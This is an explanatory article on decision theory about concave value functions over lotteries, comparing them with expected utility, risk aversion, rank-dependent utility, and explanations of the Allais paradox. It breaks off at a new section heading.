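# Concave value functions over lotteries as an alternative to expected utility

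## What does it mean to value a lottery by a concave function?

In decision theory, a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes whose probabilities the chooser knows. A 50 per cent chance of $100, a 30 per cent chance of $300 and a 20 per cent chance of $200 make up one lottery. A certain $100 is also a lottery, with all its probability on one outcome. The standard theory of how to rank lotteries is expected utility theory. It gives each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and values a lottery L by the average of those numbers, each weighted by its probability:

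EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Machina (1990) recounts in *Choice Under Uncertainty* that Pascal and Fermat valued a gamble by its expected payoff in money, which is linear in both the payoffs and the probabilities. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli then replaced each payoff by its utility, to explain why nobody would pay a large sum to play a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payoff. The result was expected utility, which gave up linearity in the payoffs but kept it in the probabilities.

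A concave value function V assigns a number to each whole lottery, with higher numbers for better lotteries. It also gives up the remaining linearity in one direction, by allowing a random mixture of two lotteries to be worth more than either of them. Economists have used such functions to model people who choose cautiously because they have several utility functions in mind, a motive that *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) mentions as one source of these preferences. Researchers in agent foundations, the study of how idealised agents reason and choose, have adopted them as a weaker replacement for utility functions.

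### Lotteries as points, mixtures as lines

Three outcomes, x₁, x₂ and x₃, ordered from worst to best, are enough to illustrate the subject in a diagram. Their probabilities, p₁, p₂ and p₃, sum to one, so any two of them determine the lottery. Machina plots p₁ horizontally and p₃ vertically, and the possible lotteries fill a triangle. HET Website's *The Early Debates* credits a diagram of this kind to the economist Jacob Marschak in 1950. Each corner represents one outcome for certain, points on an edge give one outcome zero probability, and points inside the triangle represent lotteries in which all three outcomes are possible.

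The mixture pA + (1−p)B is the lottery that gives lottery A with probability p and lottery B otherwise. Suppose A yields the worst outcome with probability 0.2 and the middle one with probability 0.8, while B yields the worst with probability 0.6 and the best with probability 0.4. With p = 0.5, the mixture yields the worst, middle and best outcomes with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In the triangle, A is at (0.2, 0), B is at (0.6, 0.4) and this mixture is at (0.4, 0.2), the midpoint of the line segment between A and B. As p rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along that segment from B to A.

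Putting the mixture at a single point in the diagram assumes that a coin toss followed by a lottery is equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Princeton University's *Risk Aversion* (2009), a set of lecture notes, points out that people who enjoy gambling for its own sake break this assumption, because they care how the uncertainty resolves. Concave value functions keep the assumption and differ from expected utility in another way.

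An expected-utility maximiser's indifference curves, or sets of equally good points, are parallel straight lines in this triangle. If p₁ rises by one unit, p₃ must rise by (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) / (u(x₃) − u(x₂)) to keep EU fixed, and that ratio is the same everywhere. As Machina notes, the slope of one indifference curve therefore determines the person's preferences over the entire triangle.

### What the independence axiom does

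John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 which preferences have this form. Write A ≽ B when the chooser finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B when A is strictly better, and A ∼ B when the two are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives their axioms in a form close to this one:

- Completeness: the chooser can compare any two lotteries, so A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
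- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then some mixture of the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one, so B ∼ pA + (1−p)C for some p between 0 and 1.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred. For every C and every p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

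Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

Machina reports the usual defence of independence, which uses a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, you get C whatever you chose. If it lands heads, you are back to choosing between A and B. Your choice matters only if the coin lands heads, so it seems you should choose as you would have without the coin. A defender of concave value functions has to reject some step in this argument, because independence is what makes V linear.

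The proof is constructive, and the Princeton notes give its outline. Let H be the best lottery and L the worst, with H ≻ L. Independence implies that shifting weight from L to H always improves a mixture of the two. Continuity then supplies, for each lottery A, a mixture of H and L exactly as good as A, and the previous step makes its weight unique. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a mechanised proof of the theorem, singles out this unique mixture as the key to building the utility function. Let V(A) be the weight on H in that mixture. Now take any mixture pA + (1−p)B. Independence lets one replace A by its equivalent mixture of H and L, and then B by its own, without changing how good the whole is. The result is a lottery that gives H with probability pV(A) + (1−p)V(B) and L otherwise. Hence

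V(pA + (1−p)B) = pV(A) + (1−p)V(B),

which is what linearity in the probabilities means. Breaking a lottery down into its separate outcomes, one at a time, turns this into the expected-utility formula. The converse takes one line: if V is linear, mixing A and B with the same C multiplies the difference V(A) − V(B) by p and cannot change its sign.

It follows at once that an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a mixture to both its parts:

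1. EU(pA + (1−p)B) = pEU(A) + (1−p)EU(B), by linearity.
2. A weighted average of two numbers is never larger than the larger of them, so the mixture is never better than the better part.

*Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney 2026), an experimental study of people who choose mixtures anyway, starts from this fact. Scott Garrabrant, who works on agent foundations, concludes more generally in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* that an agent that obeys the four axioms never strictly prefers a lottery to all of the certain outcomes. Such an agent may toss a coin between options that tie for best, but it never has a reason to. Garrabrant wants to allow agents that do have a reason, so he gives up the independence axiom.

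### Concave in money, concave in probabilities

In the theory of risk, "concave" often describes a utility function over money, which is easy to confuse with a concave function over lotteries. Take u(x) = √x, where x is an amount of money in dollars. A fair coin toss between $0 and $100 has expected utility ½·0 + ½·10 = 5. A certain $50, the same amount on average, has utility √50, or about 7.07. Someone with this utility function prefers the certain $50 and would swap the coin toss for as little as $25, since √25 = 5. This is standard risk aversion, and it results from the concavity of u over money.

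The value in this example is linear in the probabilities. If the $100 comes with probability p, the lottery is worth 10p. The square root applies only to amounts of money. The certain $50 is the average of two such amounts, whereas the coin toss is a mixture of two lotteries. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) treats linearity in a lottery's probabilities and concavity in its prizes as separate assumptions of the economic model of risk aversion. In the triangle, a concave u changes the slope of the indifference lines but keeps them straight. With outcomes of $0, $25 and $100, the slope is 1/3 if u is the dollar amount and 1 if u is its square root.

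For concavity in the probabilities, drop money altogether. Let there be two outcomes, X and Y, let p be the probability of X, and let

V(p) = √(p(1−p)).

X and Y are each worth 0 when certain, and a fair coin flip between them is worth 0.5. A 20 per cent chance of X is worth √0.16 = 0.4, and so is an 80 per cent chance. The graph of V is the upper half of a circle with radius 0.5, so every chord lies below the curve. The curve is steepest at the ends. Increasing the chance of X from 0 to 1 per cent raises V from 0 to about 0.1, a fifth of the value of the coin flip.

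No utility function on X and Y can reproduce this ranking. X and Y are equally good, so any u must give them the same number, and every lottery between them then has the same expected utility. The ranking also violates independence. Since X ∼ Y, mixing each of them half and half with Y should, by independence, give equally good lotteries. But ½Y + ½Y is Y, worth 0, while ½X + ½Y is the fair coin, worth 0.5. Each outcome is worth 0 on its own, so the coin's value belongs to the lottery as a whole. How this kind of concavity relates to risk aversion is a separate question, because outside expected utility theory risk aversion no longer reduces to the shape of u.

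### Concave and quasi-concave

A value function is concave in probabilities if, for all lotteries A and B and every p between 0 and 1,

V(pA + (1−p)B) ≥ pV(A) + (1−p)V(B).

Linear functions satisfy this with equality, so expected utility is the limiting case of a concave value function and no rival to it. A weaker condition, quasi-concavity, says only that a mixture is never worse than the worse of its parts:

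V(pA + (1−p)B) ≥ min{V(A), V(B)}.

Every concave function is quasi-concave, since a weighted average of two numbers is never below the smaller one. In the triangle, quasi-concavity means that the lotteries at least as good as any given one form a convex set, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

A chooser is mixture-loving if it sometimes strictly prefers a mixture to both its parts, as with √(p(1−p)). It is mixture-averse if it sometimes strictly prefers both parts to the mixture, as with max{p, 1−p}, which values each certain outcome at 1 and the fair coin at only 0.5. Quasi-concavity rules out mixture aversion and permits mixture love but does not require it. A chooser whose V is neither linear nor quasi-concave could be mixture-loving in one part of the triangle and mixture-averse in another.

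Unlike the other three properties, concavity depends on the particular numbers V assigns to lotteries. Applying an increasing function to V can remove concavity but leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. The Princeton notes give the example of e raised to the power of EU, which ranks lotteries as expected utility does but is no longer an expectation. The square root of a non-negative expected utility also preserves the ranking. It is concave in the probabilities, often strictly, yet the person it describes obeys independence and never prefers a mixture to both its parts. Conversely, (p(1−p))² ranks lotteries exactly as √(p(1−p)) does but is not concave. Its value at a 10 per cent chance of X is 0.0081, which is less than 0.0128, the midpoint of its values at 0 and 20 per cent. So the concavity of V does not by itself imply a taste for mixtures, and a formula that is not concave may still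 give the same ranking as one that is.

How much the difference between concavity and quasi-concavity matters depends on what the values of V represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an old division over utility functions between realists, who think they measure something such as desirability, and those who see them as a convenient way to represent preferences. The same division applies to V. If V only represents choices, quasi-concavity is the meaningful property. Concavity matters when the values themselves mean something, or when one wants to add up the values of several agents, because a sum of concave functions is concave, while a sum of quasi-concave functions may not even be quasi-concave.

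In *Concave Utility Question* (2023), Garrabrant orders conditions on preferences over lotteries from weakest to strongest. The weakest requires only that some function represent the preferences, and the stronger ones successively require that function to be quasi-concave, continuous, concave, and linear. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that a linear function represents any preferences that satisfy independence and the other three axioms. Requiring concavity but not linearity is awkward, because some quasi-concave rankings have no concave representation.

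Economists call preferences "convex" when the value function that represents them is quasi-concave, because the adjective describes the set of better lotteries, not the function. Quah and Tang define convex preferences by the rule that if A ≽ B, then every mixture of the two is at least as good as B. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) states the equivalence with quasi-concavity as a proposition. "Quasi-convex preferences" refers to the opposite attitude toward mixtures. Dillenberger and Segal (2025), in *Allocation Mechanisms with Mixture-Averse Preferences*, use the term, preceded by "strict", for people who dislike mixtures. Sarver (2018), in *Dynamic Mixture-Averse Preferences*, avoids the confusion by naming his main axiom "mixture aversion".

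### The lowest of several linear functions

A simple way to construct a concave value function is to take several utility functions, compute a lottery's expected utility under each, and let V be the lowest result. Each expected utility is linear, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. To see this, pick the utility function that gives the lowest value to the mixture pA + (1−p)B. Under that function, the mixture's value is the weighted average of the values of A and B. V(A) and V(B) are the lowest values of A and B under any of the functions, so neither exceeds the value used in that average. The mixture is therefore worth at least pV(A) + (1−p)V(B).

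With two outcomes, suppose one utility function gives X the value 1 and Y the value 0, and the other does the reverse. If X has probability p, the expected utilities are p and 1−p. The graph of the lower one is a tent that rises from 0 to 0.5 at p = 0.5 and falls back to 0. The half-circle √(p(1−p)), which is the geometric mean of the two expected utilities, meets the tent at both ends and in the middle and lies above it elsewhere. For example, a 20 per cent chance of X is worth 0.2 on the tent and 0.4 on the half-circle.

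A third outcome, Z, shows that such an agent does not randomise for its own sake. Suppose both utility functions give Z the value 0.4. Then Z for certain is worth 0.4 and X and Y for certain are each worth 0, so the agent prefers a fair coin between X and Y, which is worth 0.5, to any of the three for certain. If both functions instead give Z the value 0.6, Z for certain is the best choice. The lower of two expected utilities is never above their average. That average is 0.5 for any lottery between X and Y, and it rises towards 0.6 as the probability of Z increases. The agent mixes only when no single outcome does well enough by both utility functions. In the triangle, its indifference curves are straight lines with a kink where X and Y are equally likely.

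The converse question, whether every concave value function is a worst case over some set of utility functions, is harder, and the answer depends on conditions. Garrabrant observed in 2023 that he had been thinking about the same mathematical object as Vanessa Kosoy and a researcher who writes under the name Diffractor. He compared the difference between their approaches to the two ways of defining a convex set, as a set that contains the line between any two of its points or as an intersection of half-planes. By his account, Diffractor and Kosoy read a concave value function as the worst case over a set of possible utility functions, and its appeal is the guarantee it offers whichever of them is right. He reads it as a capacity for compromise, because an agent that gets at least half the good from a 50 per cent chance of what it wants can merge with others through tools such as Nash bargaining,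 which chooses the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains.

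## Is a concave value function the same thing as risk aversion?

A concave value function is not the same thing as risk aversion. Several of the best-known models of risk-averse choice have convex value functions, and some agents with concave value functions are risk-seeking.

Risk aversion concerns the spread of outcomes. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) uses the usual definition, under which a risk-averse chooser never prefers a mean-preserving spread of a lottery to the lottery itself. A mean-preserving spread has the same average payoff but more widely scattered payoffs. A weaker definition requires only that the chooser never prefer a lottery to its average payoff for certain. Both definitions need outcomes that can be averaged, such as amounts of money. A value function can be concave in the probabilities whatever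 the outcomes are. For example, √(p(1−p)) is concave in p even if the outcomes X and Y are two holidays.

Under expected utility, both definitions come down to a concave u. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that this conflates two different reasons for avoiding risk. In her example, Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk going home with nothing. Both prefer $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100, so under expected utility both must have a concave u, which fits Alice but not Bob.

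The error also leads to wrong predictions at other stakes. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. If an expected-utility maximiser with a concave u turns down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum. Hardly anyone is that cautious. To describe Bob's caution without making his utility function concave, a theory must make value nonlinear in the probabilities, and value can be either concave or convex in them.

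### Mean and variance

A simple model of Bob, familiar from finance, values a lottery by its average payoff minus a penalty for variance:

V(L) = E(x) − λ·Var(x), with λ > 0.

A mean-preserving spread leaves the first term alone and raises the variance, so this chooser is risk-averse. Now mix two lotteries A and B whose average payoffs are m(A) and m(B). The variance of the mixture is

Var(pA + (1−p)B) = p·Var(A) + (1−p)·Var(B) + p(1−p)(m(A) − m(B))².

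The last term appears because the mixture adds uncertainty about which of the two averages applies. This term is never negative, so variance is concave in the probabilities, and subtracting variance makes V convex.

Suppose λ = 0.005. A coin flip between $0 and $200 has mean 100 and variance 10,000, so its value is 100 − 0.005 × 10,000 = 50, the same as $50 for certain. Using a second coin flip to choose between the sure $50 and the first flip gives a lottery with mean 75 and variance 5,625. Its value is about 46.9, less than the value of either option alone. The variance penalty therefore makes this agent both risk-averse and mixture-averse.

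Reversing the sign of the variance term gives V(L) = E(x) + λ·Var(x), which is concave in the probabilities but describes a gambler who likes spread. So neither concavity nor risk aversion implies the other.

Mean–variance preferences can rank a gamble below its worst outcome, a well-known defect that limits what this example can show. With the same λ, a coin flip between $0 and $500 has a value of −62.5, which is less than the value of $0 for certain, even though the flip never pays less than $0.

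### Weighting the probabilities

Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, does avoid it. List the outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. Then

V(L) = u(x₁) + w(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The formula starts with the worst outcome, which is the least the chooser can get. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of that improvement. The weighting function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. If w(P) = P, the formula reduces to expected utility.

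Buchak calls her version risk-weighted expected utility and writes r for the weighting function. She applies r to the chooser's own degrees of belief, whereas Quiggin takes the probabilities as given. For lotteries with known probabilities, the two formulas are the same. Her standard example is r(p) = p² with a utility function linear in money, as Bob's is. A coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = $25. A lottery that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼, and $4 with probability ¼ has an average payoff of $2 but is worth 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.0625 × 2, or about $1.38.

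Buchak identifies risk aversion in the strict sense with a convex risk function r. When r is convex, an extra percentage point of probability adds more value the likelier the improvement already is, so the last point, which makes the improvement certain, adds the most.

A convex weighting function w makes V convex. Each Pᵢ is a sum of probabilities, so its value for a mixture of two lotteries is the weighted average of its values for the two lotteries. If w is convex, w(Pᵢ) for the mixture is at most the weighted average of w(Pᵢ) for the two lotteries. V multiplies these weights by nonnegative utility differences and adds the results, so the mixture's value is at most the weighted average of the two lotteries' values.

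For Bob, with r(p) = p², $25 for certain and the $0/$100 coin flip are each worth $25. A half-and-half mixture of the two gives at least $25 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25. Its value is 0.5625 × 25 + 0.0625 × 75 = $18.75, a quarter less than either part. Bob values the mixture less because the $25 is no longer certain, and certainty was much of its value to him.

When w is strictly convex, no function that ranks lotteries as V does can be concave. Yang (2020) shows this in a chapter of *Risk and Welfare* written with Peter Wakker. Suppose that rank-dependent utility holds with a strictly increasing w and at least three outcomes that differ in value. Then V is quasi-concave if and only if w is concave, and a mixture is never better than the better of its parts if and only if w is convex. Both conditions depend only on the ranking, so they hold or fail for every function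 that represents it, and a concave function must be quasi-concave.

The proof treats the Pᵢ as amounts of money and w as a utility function over them. Mixing two lotteries is then like averaging amounts of money, so a known theorem about concave utility applies. The third outcome is essential because with only two, V rises with the probability of the better one, whatever the shape of w, so no two different lotteries are equally good.

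An optimist, with a concave w, is mixture-loving, and here too concavity goes together with a taste for risk. If w(p) = √p and u is linear, the $0/$100 coin flip is worth about $70.71, well above its average payoff of $50. A half-and-half mixture of that flip with a sure $70.71 is worth about $75.88, more than either one alone.

People seem to fit neither description exactly. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, summarises the empirical estimates as curves that are concave for small probabilities and convex for larger ones, with w(p) = p at about p = 1/3. By Yang's theorem, someone with such a curve is mixture-loving over some lotteries and mixture-averse over others.

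In the extreme case where r(p) = 0 for every p below 1, the agent ranks lotteries by their worst possible outcome. A mixture of two lotteries contains the possible outcomes of both, so its worst outcome is the worse of theirs, and mixing never helps. This rule is easy to confuse with the worst-case functions of the previous section, which take the lowest expected utility over several utility functions. An agent with one of those functions is pessimistic about which utility function applies, but takes the probabilities of the outcomes at face value.

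### Straight indifference curves, and curves of either kind

Chew Soo Hong, Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul developed theories in which an agent can be risk-averse and have no attitude to mixtures at all. Their common axiom is betweenness. If A is better than B, every proper mixture of the two lies strictly between them, and if A and B are equally good, so is every mixture. In Dekel's general form, the value of a lottery is the number v that solves

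v = p₁u(x₁, v) + … + pₙu(xₙ, v).

For any fixed v, the equation is linear in the probabilities, so the lotteries worth v lie on a straight line in the triangle. These lines are all parallel under expected utility, but here the utilities can change with v, so the lines can have different slopes.

In Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, outcomes worse than the lottery's own value get 1 + β times the usual weight in the average. Let u be linear and β = 1. A coin flip between $0 and $100 is then worth (0.5 × 100)/(0.5 + 2 × 0.5), about $33.33. This is less than its expected value of $50, so the agent is risk-averse. Any mixture of the coin flip and a sure $33.33 is also worth $33.33. Although a chance p of $100 is worth 100p/(2−p), which is convex in p, the indifference curves are straight, so the agent is indifferent to mixing lotteries it values equally.

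Chew, Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed a quadratic form in 1991:

V(L) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢpⱼφ(xᵢ, xⱼ), where φ(x, y) = φ(y, x).

V is the average score φ(x, y) over all pairs of independent draws x and y from the lottery. Along the line from one lottery to another, V is a quadratic function of the mixing weight p, and the sign of the p² term determines whether it curves upward or downward. Mean–variance preferences have φ(x, y) = (x + y)/2 − (λ/2)(x − y)², since the variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws, and their V is convex. If φ is instead ½ for a pair of different outcomes and 0 for a matching pair, then with two outcomes V = p(1−p), which is concave and ranks lotteries exactly as the half-circle √(p(1−p)) does. The quadratic form alone therefore doesn't determine whether mixtures are attractive.

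### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous evidence against expected utility. Buchak presents it as two choices. The first is between a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise. Most people choose the chance of $5 million, since the odds are almost the same and the prize is much larger. The second is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most people choose the certain $1 million.

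No utility function fits both choices. The first requires

0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1M),

and the second requires the reverse inequality. The independence axiom is what forces the two choices together. In both, the chooser has an 11 per cent chance of facing a decision between a sure $1 million and a gamble that gives $5 million ten times out of eleven and nothing otherwise. The remaining 89 per cent is the same for both options, $0 in the first choice and $1 million in the second. By independence that common part cannot matter.

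Rank-dependent utility accounts for the pattern with a convex weighting function. Suppose a mixture-averse agent has r(p) = p² and gives $0, $1 million and $5 million the utilities 0, 1 and 2. The 10 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and the 11 per cent chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121. The sure million is worth 1, more than the alternative gamble's 0.9901, because the last percentage point of probability has almost twice the weight it has in expected utility.

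A concave value function can produce the same choices. Let V be the lower of two expected utilities, with the following values for $0, $1 million and $5 million:

- u₁ = (0.5, 0.9, 0.92)
- u₂ = (0, 1, 1.5)

| Lottery | Under u₁ | Under u₂ | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M for certain | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 89% $1M, 10% $5M, 1% $0 | 0.898 | 1.04 | 0.898 |
| 11% $1M, 89% $0 | 0.544 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10% $5M, 90% $0 | 0.542 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

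The agent takes the sure $1 million in one choice and the chance of $5 million in the other. Each utility function is consistent on its own. Trading an 11 per cent chance of $1 million for a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing always lowers expected utility by 0.002 under u₁ and raises it by 0.04 under u₂. So u₁ ranks the safer option higher in both choices, while u₂ ranks the riskier one higher.

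The function that gives the lower score changes. When all the lotteries on offer are good, it is u₁, because u₁ rises little above $1 million. Replacing the common 89 per cent chance of $1 million with an 89 per cent chance of nothing lowers the scores under u₁ by 0.356, since u₁ puts $0 only 0.4 below $1 million. Under u₂ the gap is 1, so the scores fall by 0.89. This larger drop takes u₂ below u₁, so the bold function, u₂, now determines the choice.

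This agent is also mixture-loving, even though both of its utility functions rank more money above less. A 50 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 0.71 (under u₁), and so is a 71 per cent chance of $1 million (under u₂). A coin flip between these two lotteries scores 0.747 under u₁ and 0.73 under u₂, so it is worth 0.73, the lower of the two. We therefore can't tell from the Allais pattern whether someone likes mixtures, because both a convex V and a concave V fit it.

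Concavity allows the Allais pattern but does not predict it, because the agent's choices depend on the values of the two utility functions relative to each other. Subtracting 0.5 from every value of u₁ does not change how u₁ alone ranks lotteries, but u₁ is then never above u₂, so it alone determines the agent's choices. The agent becomes an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who takes the safer option both times. Other pairs of functions produce the opposite of what Allais found. With (0.5, 0.6, 0.65) and (0, 1, 1.05), the agent gives up the sure million in the second choice and takes the 11 per cent chance of $1 million in the first.

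Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues go further and write that Fabio Maccheroni's 2002 model, in which a lottery's value is its lowest expected utility over a set of utility functions, cannot address this kind of behaviour because even a certain outcome has several evaluations. That reason is not enough by itself, since the sure million has two evaluations in the table, 0.9 and 1, and the pattern still appears. Their conclusion does hold when all the functions in the set give the best outcome the same value. Such sets fit another of Maccheroni's axioms, which requires independence for mixtures with the best outcome.

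If we measure each outcome by its shortfall from $5 million, the agent minimises the largest expected shortfall. Let a be the largest shortfall that any function in the set assigns to $1 million, and let b be the largest shortfall that any function in the set assigns to $0.

1. The sure million has a largest shortfall of a, and its rival's is at most 0.89a + 0.01b. Preferring the sure million therefore requires b > 11a.
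2. The 10 per cent chance of $5 million has a largest shortfall of 0.9b, and its rival's is at most 0.11a + 0.89b. Preferring the chance of $5 million requires b < 11a.

The two conditions contradict each other. The pair in the table avoids the contradiction because u₁ and u₂ give $5 million different values, 0.92 and 1.5, but this breaks Maccheroni's axiom. When each of the two poor lotteries is mixed half and half with $5 million, u₁ determines the value of both mixtures. The one containing the 11 per cent chance of $1 million then has the higher value, 0.732 to 0.731.

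### The lowest certainty equivalent

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues remove the dependence on how the functions line up. Their agent also has a set W of utility functions over money, all of them increasing. For each function v in the set, the agent works out the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that v ranks as exactly as good as the lottery, and then takes the lowest:

V(L) = the lowest c(L, v) over all v in W, where c(L, v) = v⁻¹(E[v(x)]).

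They call this cautious expected utility. Adding a constant to v or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change c. In their example, a person can imagine valuing an even chance of $0 or $10,000 at anything from $3,500 to $4,500, and will pay at most $3,500 for it. A sure amount has no such range, because every function in the set values a certain $3,500 at $3,500. Caution therefore lowers the value of risky lotteries but not of certain ones.

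The function is quasi-concave, for much the same reason that the lowest expected utility is concave. Suppose v is the utility in W that gives a mixture of A and B its lowest certainty equivalent. Under v, the mixture is no worse than the worse of A and B, and A and B each have a certainty equivalent at least as high as their value, so the mixture's value is at least the lower of theirs. The function need not be concave, though. If W contains only the square root, a chance p of $100 is worth 100p² dollars, which is convex in p, even though the ranking follows expected utility.

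Their worked example uses a second version of Allais's problem. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and then between a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. The second pair is the first with all chances of winning divided by four. Of 95 subjects, 80 per cent took the sure $3,000. More than half of the 95 chose both the sure $3,000 and the 20 per cent chance of $4,000, which no expected-utility maximiser with strict preferences would do.

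Let W contain −e^(−0.0002x) and x^0.8. The first function gives the 80 per cent chance of $4,000 its lowest certainty equivalent, about $2,904, which is less than $3,000. For the second pair, x^0.8 gives the lowest certainty equivalents, about $535 for the chance of $4,000 and $530 for the chance of $3,000. As in the two-utility example, the agent switches because neither function gives the lowest certainty equivalent for every lottery. For sums below $1,000, x^0.8 is the more risk-averse function, so it always determines the value of lotteries confined to such sums, and the agent obeys independence among them. This agrees with experiments in which Allais-type choices become rarer at small stakes. Rank-dependent utility has trouble explaining this finding because its weights depend on how outcomes rank, not on how far apart they are.

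The axiom behind the model is negative certainty independence. If a lottery is at least as good as a sure amount, it stays at least as good when one mixes both, in the same proportion, with any third lottery. Mixing removes the certainty of the sure amount, so it can only make that side less attractive relative to the lottery. Together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and a preference for more money, this axiom is equivalent to the formula. Rank-dependent utility, the other leading explanation of the Allais paradox, satisfies the axiom only when it reduces to expected utility.

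Whether the cautious agent is risk-averse depends on the functions in W. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, after removing functions that never give the lowest value, the agent is risk-averse if and only if every remaining function is concave in money, and risk-seeking if and only if every one is convex in money. A risk-seeking agent of this kind prefers spread-out payoffs even though its V is quasi-concave. It can still show the attraction to certainty that the axiom allows, because it is unsure how much it likes risk.

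The evidence for the axiom is mostly indirect. Many experiments have found fewer Allais-type choices once neither option is certain. In John Conlisk's 1989 experiment, violations of expected utility fell from about 50 per cent to about 32 per cent when every option put some probability on every prize. Other studies found a reverse certainty effect, which the model does not allow. In 2015 Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues knew of no comprehensive test of the axiom. Their later paper, *Caution and Reference Effects* (2022), extends the idea beyond the certainty effect. It derives loss aversion and the endowment effect, people's reluctance to part with what they own, from the same uncertainty about which utility to use.

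### Mixing outcomes instead of probabilities

Much of the confusion between concavity and risk aversion comes from two meanings of the word "mix". Suppose one bet pays $100 if a coin lands heads and another pays $100 if it lands tails. Owning half of each averages their outcomes, which removes the risk because you get $50 however the coin lands. Tossing a second coin to decide which bet to hold averages their probabilities instead, so you still face an even chance of $100 or nothing, the same risk as with either bet alone.

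Risk aversion goes with a liking for averaging outcomes. Wakker and Yang (2019), in *A powerful tool for analyzing concave/convex utility and weighting functions*, show that an expected-utility maximiser likes averaging outcomes, meaning they never rank the average below the worse of the two bets, if and only if u is concave. Under rank-dependent utility, the condition is that u is concave and the weighting function is convex. Yang adds that, for lotteries with known probabilities, this liking is equivalent to aversion to mean-preserving spreads under rank-dependent utility with continuous preferences.

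An agent can like averaging outcomes but dislike averaging probabilities. In Menahem Yaari's dual theory, which is rank-dependent utility with u linear in money, a convex weighting function produces both attitudes. Wakker and Yang (2021) point out in *Concave/convex weighting and utility functions for risk* that the two attitudes are logically equivalent in this theory, though they are distinct in general. Bob, with his linear utility and r(p) = p², is an agent of this type, so his risk aversion and his mixture aversion are the same property.

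Outside such special theories, a quasi-concave V and risk aversion can occur together. Yang reports a 1989 result of Dekel's that if preferences are continuous and quasi-concave in the probabilities, aversion to mean-preserving spreads is equivalent to a preference for diversification, meaning for averaging outcomes. Without expected utility, risk aversion alone does not guarantee this preference.

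In *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, Dean and Ortoleva build a theory on a version of the first operation that averages utilities instead of dollars. The halfway point between $0 and $10 is the amount whose utility is halfway between theirs, which is $5 if utility is linear and less if marginal utility diminishes. To combine two lotteries, they assume some correlation between them and take the halfway point of each pair of results. If two coin flips each pay $10 or $0, combining them gives the original coin flip when their payoffs always match, and the halfway amount for certain when their payoffs always differ.

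Their hedging axiom requires that when two lotteries are equally good, every combination of this kind is at least as good as either. An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent to all such combinations, however concave u may be, because they leave expected utility unchanged. A strict preference for them therefore reveals a dislike of risk that the curvature of u cannot explain, which is Bob's attitude and not Alice's. For known probabilities, the axiom and some standard conditions lead to

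V(L) = the lowest RDU(L, w) over a set of weighting functions w, all convex,

where RDU(L, w) is the rank-dependent value of L under w. This agent has one utility function and several ways to weight probabilities, whereas the cautious agent of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues has one set of probabilities and several utility functions.

The extra weighting functions allow a kind of pessimism that rank-dependent utility rules out. Dean and Ortoleva compare two lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes. The first pays $0, $1 or $10,000, and the second pays $0, $9,999 or $10,000. A single weighting function must give the middle prize the same weight in both, even though $1 is close to the worst prize in the first lottery and $9,999 is close to the best in the second. With several functions to choose from, the agent can overweight the $1 and underweight the $9,999.

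A preference for hedging in their sense does not make V concave in the probabilities. With a single weighting function, V is convex, and the agent is mixture-averse unless the weighting function is linear. With several weighting functions, V is the minimum of several convex functions, and that minimum can curve either way. Like cautious expected utility, their theory fits Allais's original choices and rules out the opposite pattern. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe the exact relation between the two models as an open question.

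## Do people prefer mixtures to their parts?

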